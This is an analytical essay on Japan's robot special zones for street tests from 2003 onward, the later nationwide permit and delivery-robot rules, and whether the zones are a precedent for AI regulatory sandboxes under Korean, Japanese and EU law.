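Other regions followed Fukuoka, and by early 2005 Gifu Prefecture had a zone, as did Kanagawa Prefecture with the city of Kawasaki. Wakamatsu counted four zones in 2006. The fourth was probably in Osaka, in the Kansai region, which the 2015 paper lists. Outside Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, each zone had held only one or two street experiments. All the zones had the same legal measure, so it can't explain the difference in activity. Fukuoka had local companies with robots to test, and its plan included practical help, such as empty shops where teams could store and charge their machines.

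The official evaluation contains little evidence about companies and jobs. A government committee reviewed measure 103 in its report of January 2005, only fourteen months after the approval. The report's annex gives figures for some other measures. Kobe, for example, had attracted 32 information technology companies to its zone and extended the stays of 17 foreign engineers. The annex gives no figures for the robot zones. Gifu reported more enthusiasm for robot research, Kanagawa and Kawasaki said that residents had seen the latest rescue robots, and Fukuoka said that residents had become more interested in robots and understood them better.

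These thin results did not count against the measure because, according to the committee's August 2005 report, the ministry in charge of a rule had to prove that an exception did harm. Exceptions that did no clear harm were supposed to go nationwide quickly, and 53 of the first 75 measures did. The committee found that robot tests would cause no harm and recommended extending measure 103 to all of Japan by March 2006. This finding concerned safety and traffic and did not settle whether the zone had created an industry.

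### From Fukuoka to the whole country

In January 2006 the National Police Agency issued rules that made the permission procedure available throughout Japan, so a developer in Sapporo could apply for a street test on the same legal basis as one in Fukuoka. Weng, Chen and Sun do not mention this change, although it happened more than three years before their paper came out, and they present the zone as still having special legal status. Fukuoka's remaining advantages were its industry council and police officers who had dealt with robots before.

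The next zone, in the science city of Tsukuba north-east of Tokyo, faced a harder legal problem. In 2011 it began testing robots that people ride, such as the two-wheeled Segway. Walking robots had no clear place in traffic law, but a motorised machine with a rider counts as a vehicle. Vehicles must have brakes, lights and other equipment that meet set standards, and they are not normally allowed on the pavement. Tsukuba therefore needed exceptions to these rules from the transport ministry as well as the police.

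These tests also eventually moved out of the zone. The government scheduled an evaluation of the measure for the 2015 fiscal year. By December 2020, the National Police Agency was sending its standards for such tests to every police force in the country, according to a notice from the Ibaraki police, the force that covers Tsukuba.

### Delivery robots no longer need permission

Small delivery robots have made the most progress. In June 2021, drawing on earlier trials, officials simplified the permit procedure for remotely operated robots up to 120 cm long and 70 cm wide, with a top speed of 6 km/h. Operators had to show that they had run the robot for 240 hours in a similar environment. In return, the police checked only the paperwork and issued permits for up to a year instead of six months.

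An amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 April 2023 and created a class of "remotely operated small vehicles". Companies no longer need permission to run these vehicles on the road, but they must first notify the prefecture's public safety commission. The change applies to one kind of robot and came almost twenty years after the approval in Fukuoka.

Robots outside that class still need permission under Article 77. In April 2026, the National Police Agency told a government working group that it treats tests of these robots as having a serious effect on traffic because their technical safety is not yet established, and that prefectural rules therefore still list them among the activities requiring permission. The agency's criteria, also from April 2023, are far more detailed than the 2003 considerations. Larger or faster robots may run only where the pavement is wide enough for the number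 of pedestrians. Each robot needs an emergency stop and must halt somewhere safe if it loses its connection. Before a robot runs autonomously, a police officer or police employee must watch it and confirm that it is safe.

The rules also partly answer the liability question from the Waseda tests. The organisers must be able to pay compensation, for instance through insurance. After an accident, they must stop the experiment, including any other robots that might have the same fault. They must also preserve the operating records and hand them to the authorities if necessary. This protects the evidence a court would need, although the rules do not require an aircraft-style recorder.

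Walking robots have gained the least. The agency gave the working group two recent examples of tests, both in Aichi Prefecture in 2024 with robots meant to replace security guards. One robot walked on a pavement under manual control. The other walked autonomously in the drop-off lane of a terminal and tried a pedestrian crossing. Cones kept both robots apart from other traffic, so neither test showed how a robot would cope with a crowd, which the planners in Fukuoka had wanted to find out.

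In 2003 Kitakyushu campaigned for the right to apply for road-use permission to test robots on public roads. In May 2026 it proposed letting developers test humanoid and animal-shaped robots there without that permission. The city complained that the law recognises only pedestrians and vehicles on public roads, and that legged robots are neither.

Japan still creates new zones, under a later system called national strategic special zones. On 10 September 2026 the government decided to designate 19 municipalities in the Tokachi region of Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, for farming with AI. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Designate AI Agriculture Special Zones in Hokkaido*, a self-driving tractor must currently have a person on board whenever it uses a public road, even to get from the shed to the field. A farmer with several tractors needs a driver for each, which removes much of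 the benefit of self-driving.

In the zones, an unmanned tractor will be able to travel in convoy with a truck or other vehicle that has a driver. The municipalities had asked the police to treat the tractor as if its driver were on board, provided someone in the truck was watching it. The police replied in May that they could consider such convoys if the farmers took safety measures. Unlike measure 103, the convoy rule permits something that the law forbids elsewhere in Japan. The government will also simplify the procedures for spraying pesticides from drones and ease the requirements for the communication networks that unmanned machines need.

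## Whether the zones are a precedent for AI regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox limits a trial to certain participants, a certain place or a certain period. The supervising public authority often allows some legal flexibility, which can be a waiver, a promise not to impose fines or advice on how to comply. According to Longo (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, sandboxes are meant to make it easier for companies to enter a market and to let officials watch a technology in use and adjust how they enforce the law.

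Histories of regulatory sandboxes usually begin in London, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology companies in 2016, thirteen years after the Fukuoka zone was approved. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took it from clinical trials of medicines. Another earlier scheme began in 2004, when the central bank of the Philippines let two phone companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules. The bank issued general guidelines five years later.

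Few writers have treated the robot zones as a precedent, and specialists in AI sandboxes rarely make the comparison. The main writer to do so is Weng, whose 2015 paper argues for the zones as a way to regulate robots. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor at the University of Turin, has also described the Tokku as a kind of living laboratory for robot law. Even Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the country's present sandbox, starts its list of milestones in 2018. There is little sign that the zones influenced later sandboxes, so the case for them as a precedent has to rest on the similarity between the two.

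### Four schemes compared

The EU's AI Act has two rows in the table because it regulates sandboxes and other real-world tests separately.

| Scheme | What limits the trial | Is any law relaxed? | Who supervises | How results change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's robot measure, 2003 | The zone's boundaries and the conditions of each permit | No, but developers gain a clear way to apply | Local police | A government committee evaluates the measure and can recommend extending it nationwide |
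| Japan's sandbox, 2018 | A fixed period and a defined group of participants | Rarely | The minister responsible for the rule | Ministries must ease or remove unnecessary rules in light of the results |
| South Korea's sandbox for pavement robots, 2019 | An approved area, a fixed period and safety conditions | Yes, robots may use pavements | The trade ministry, with other authorities | Parliament changed the law in 2023 |
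| EU AI Act, sandboxes | A plan agreed with the authority and a time limit | Very little, apart from protection against fines | National authorities | Annual reports, which the European Commission considers "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, other real-world tests | An approved plan and six months, extendable by six | Yes, companies can test before completing the usual compliance checks | Market surveillance authorities | No annual reports on the tests |

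Under Japan's 2018 sandbox, a minister approves a plan only if it complies with the law, although the Cabinet Secretariat advertises testing "outside existing regulations". Companies therefore design trials to which the legal restrictions do not apply. Riding an electric scooter on a public road required a licence, so unlicensed riders tried the scooters on a university campus, which does not count as a public road. Another company tested a crypto-asset trading platform free of charge and with a limited group, so that legally it was not carrying on a business.

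Companies can ask for a real exception, but such a request takes longer to prepare. Ministers had approved 33 plans by March 2025, and the official list shows a special exception for only one, a form of mutual insurance. The 33 plans involved 152 organisations, including 113 property companies in a single trial of electronic documents for tenancy contracts.

The scooter trial also shows how much the choice of place affects the evidence. The organisers assessed safety with a questionnaire on matters such as speed, riding position and helmets. Riders and pedestrians could report how safe they felt, but a campus has little of the traffic that makes scooters dangerous. Japan nevertheless allowed people aged 16 and over to ride such scooters without a licence from July 2023. Measure 103, by contrast, had the advantage of bringing robots onto real streets.

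South Korea's regulatory sandbox, which opened in January 2019, relaxed the law for delivery robots. Traffic law treated them as cars, so they could not use the pavement. In December 2019 the trade ministry gave the robot maker Robotis an exemption for trials in Magok, a business district in western Seoul. At first a member of staff had to accompany the robot. Parliament amended the traffic law and the 2008 robot Act in 2023, and certified robots may now use pavements throughout the country.

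The Korean change took about four years, while Japan's law on delivery robots came nearly twenty years after the Fukuoka approval. The comparison favours Korea, because companies abroad were already running delivery robots commercially by 2019, whereas the robots in Fukuoka were university prototypes. But Korea's trials did test the activity that parliament later legalised, on the kind of pavement the robots would use.

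### The EU's sandboxes in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Its high-risk category includes software that filters job applicants. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, although states may share one. In a sandbox, a company and the supervising authority agree on a plan for a trial, which the authority then advises on and supervises. The authority can suspend the trial if there is no way to reduce a significant risk. At the end, it writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act.

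The original deadline for setting up the sandboxes was 2 August 2026, and few governments were on course to meet it. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's researchers, who found that in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running and sixteen states had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has admitted twelve high-risk systems. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not adopted the detailed rules meant to guide the states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

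An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, now in force, gave member states another year to open their sandboxes and postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates for those rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company with a stand-alone high-risk system will have four months there before the rules apply. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Commission's AI Office may now also set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

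Companies may not find the sandboxes attractive. Taking part is voluntary, and Ahern mentions concerns about confidentiality, the lack of power to relax legal rules and the limited value of the exit report, which does not create a presumption that the system complies. The protection against fines also does little for a company working in a laboratory, which has few duties under the Act to breach. The Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

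Under Article 60, companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions without entering a sandbox. They submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, suggests that this route might draw companies away from sandboxes, which require them to cooperate with the supervisor. Regulators would then learn less, since the duty to publish lessons and suggest revisions applies to sandboxes. Developers in Fukuoka, by contrast, needed a permit, so at least one police officer had to consider each application.

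### Were the zones sandboxes?

The argument for treating the zones as a precedent has three premises: that they were sandboxes in the relevant sense, that they worked, and that regulators can apply what made them work to AI.

The first claim is partly true. The zones had geographical limits and a supervising authority, and their results reached the national government. But measure 103 mainly made it possible to get a permit under the existing Article 77 procedure, and it did not limit how many people a robot might meet.

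Longo compares sandboxes with experimental statutes, which define an experiment in advance and set aside existing rules for a whole category of products. A sandbox usually depends on decisions about individual projects and on cooperation between companies and officials. Measure 103 covered all robot walking tests in a defined area, as an experimental statute might, but the police decided on each application, as in a sandbox, and the measure set aside no rules. This makes it a poor match for the Korean sandbox but a fairly good one for the EU's, which also gives companies more guidance than freedom from existing rules.

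The zones had a different kind of supervisor from EU sandboxes, though. An authority that runs an EU sandbox advises on the same requirements that the company will have to meet when it sells the product. The police in Fukuoka were responsible for traffic. They could learn whether a robot blocked a pavement, but they had no part in writing standards for its motors or software. The trade ministry dealt with robot safety and issued its guidelines separately, so the permit system gave no regulator complete information about the robots.

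### Did they work?

The zones succeeded in changing the law, since they led to the nationwide rules of 2006. The evidence on safety is much weaker. If none of the 86 street experiments up to June 2006 injured anyone, and all carried the same risk, they would rule out only injury rates above about 3.4% per experiment at the 95% confidence level. A rate just below that would be intolerable for a machine that makes several trips a day.

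The effect on industry is equally hard to judge, because nobody compared Fukuoka with a similar city that had no zone. Local companies might have tested their robots anyway, on private land or after persuading the police to allow it.

A trial in Italy suggests that a developer who can persuade a town to cooperate does not need a national programme to get a robot onto the street. In 2010 a robot called DustCart collected household rubbish in Peccioli, a small Tuscan town with no special zone. The organisers relied on arrangements with the local police and paid 850 euros for extra insurance. But an arrangement with one town's police does not bind another town, so the organisers would have to start again elsewhere. Japan's measure left behind a procedure that other developers could use, which is the best evidence in its favour.

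Financial sandboxes have a longer record, but it is not much clearer. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether they work. Investment in financial technology tends to rise where a regulator opens a sandbox, but policymakers report mixed results on competition. Sandboxes also use a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies they admit. Regulators select those companies, so some of them would probably have done well without help.

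### Who bears the cost of an accident

Weng's 2015 paper gives three reasons for having the zones: they let developers test the safety of their machines, can shield makers from litigation, and can ease ethical disputes about robots. The paper also warns that people could misuse the zones.

The first reason is sound, as the fall on the sloping tiles showed. The third is plausible because residents who have met a robot can argue about what it actually does, but familiarity may also make them less critical.

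Misuse could mean that a company runs an ordinary business under the name of a trial, or that a city attracts companies by asking few questions. The European Parliamentary Research Service has a similar worry that companies will pick the least strict AI sandbox. This is easier with software, since a company doesn't have to ship a robot to another city. EU law may also encourage it, because Article 58 requires the Commission's detailed rules to ensure that participation in any state's sandbox has the same legal effects across the Union, so a company would lose nothing by choosing an undemanding authority.

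Protection from litigation is the most doubtful of the three reasons. Measure 103 did not change liability law, so an injured pedestrian in Fukuoka had the same claims as anywhere else in Japan. If a zone did limit those claims, pedestrians would pay for their own injuries so that a company could develop its product. Clinical trials rely on the patient's informed consent, and Japan's 2018 sandbox also requires companies to get participants' consent, but a person walking through a shopping street has not agreed to anything.

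Supporters of a liability shield can reply that one large claim could ruin a small company, so without a shield it might never test its robots outside the laboratory. Insurance addresses this concern without limiting the victim's right to compensation, and the bill at Peccioli suggests that cover for a small robot trial need not be expensive. The EU also keeps companies liable for damage to third parties, though Article 57 spares them administrative fines if they follow their sandbox plan in good faith.

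### Setting limits for software

The evaluation would be the easiest part of the Japanese system to copy. It placed the burden of proof on the ministry that opposed an exception. The EU's annual reports put much less pressure on anyone to change a rule.

For AI, however, a presumption in favour of extension would be risky. Fourteen months were enough to find out whether robots obstructed pedestrians in Fukuoka, but some harms from software are much harder to detect. Suppose a recruitment program invites 40% of suitable men to an interview but only 36% of equally suitable women. No single rejection would look wrong, and an evaluator would need about 2,300 men and 2,300 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with fifty applicants would do little damage but would almost certainly miss the problem. By the time a trial was large enough to find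 it, about 92 women would have missed out on an interview because of the gap.

Evaluators can avoid some of this damage by running the program on old applications, where its decisions affect nobody. Developers can simulate a walking robot too, but a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real street difficult. Software is therefore sometimes easier to test safely than a robot, although testing on old applications has little to do with special zones.

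The larger difference is how far harm can spread. A robot can injure only people near it, but a company can offer the same program to users in every country on the same day, so a geographic boundary cannot contain harm from the program. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that EU sandboxes may be physical, digital or a mixture. In a digital one, the plan has to limit the users, the data or the decisions the program can make.

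Defenders of the precedent can answer that much AI will operate in particular places. A self-driving bus can keep to one route, and a hospital can restrict a diagnostic program to one ward and have a doctor check every result. The amended AI Act provides for some trials of this kind. Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products under a group of EU laws that covers cars, trains and aircraft. States that allow these tests must ensure that the authorities in charge of roads and other infrastructure cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access. Article 60a is the closest European equivalent of measure 103, and it goes further, because requirements in the product laws cannot prevent the test.

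The AI Act may not apply directly to walking robots. The Council of the EU explains that the 2026 amendment exempted products under the machinery regulation, which covers many robots, from direct application of the Act. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under that regulation.

Even for vehicles and robots, a geographical limit works only during the trial. A delivery robot that misjudges a kerb may hurt one person, but if the company then installs the same software on 5,000 robots, all of them will have the fault. Japan's rule on stopping other robots after an accident covers part of this danger. The results of a street test also apply only to the software the robot was running at the time. Regulators who want to rely on such tests for AI have to decide how much a company may change the software before it needs a new trial.
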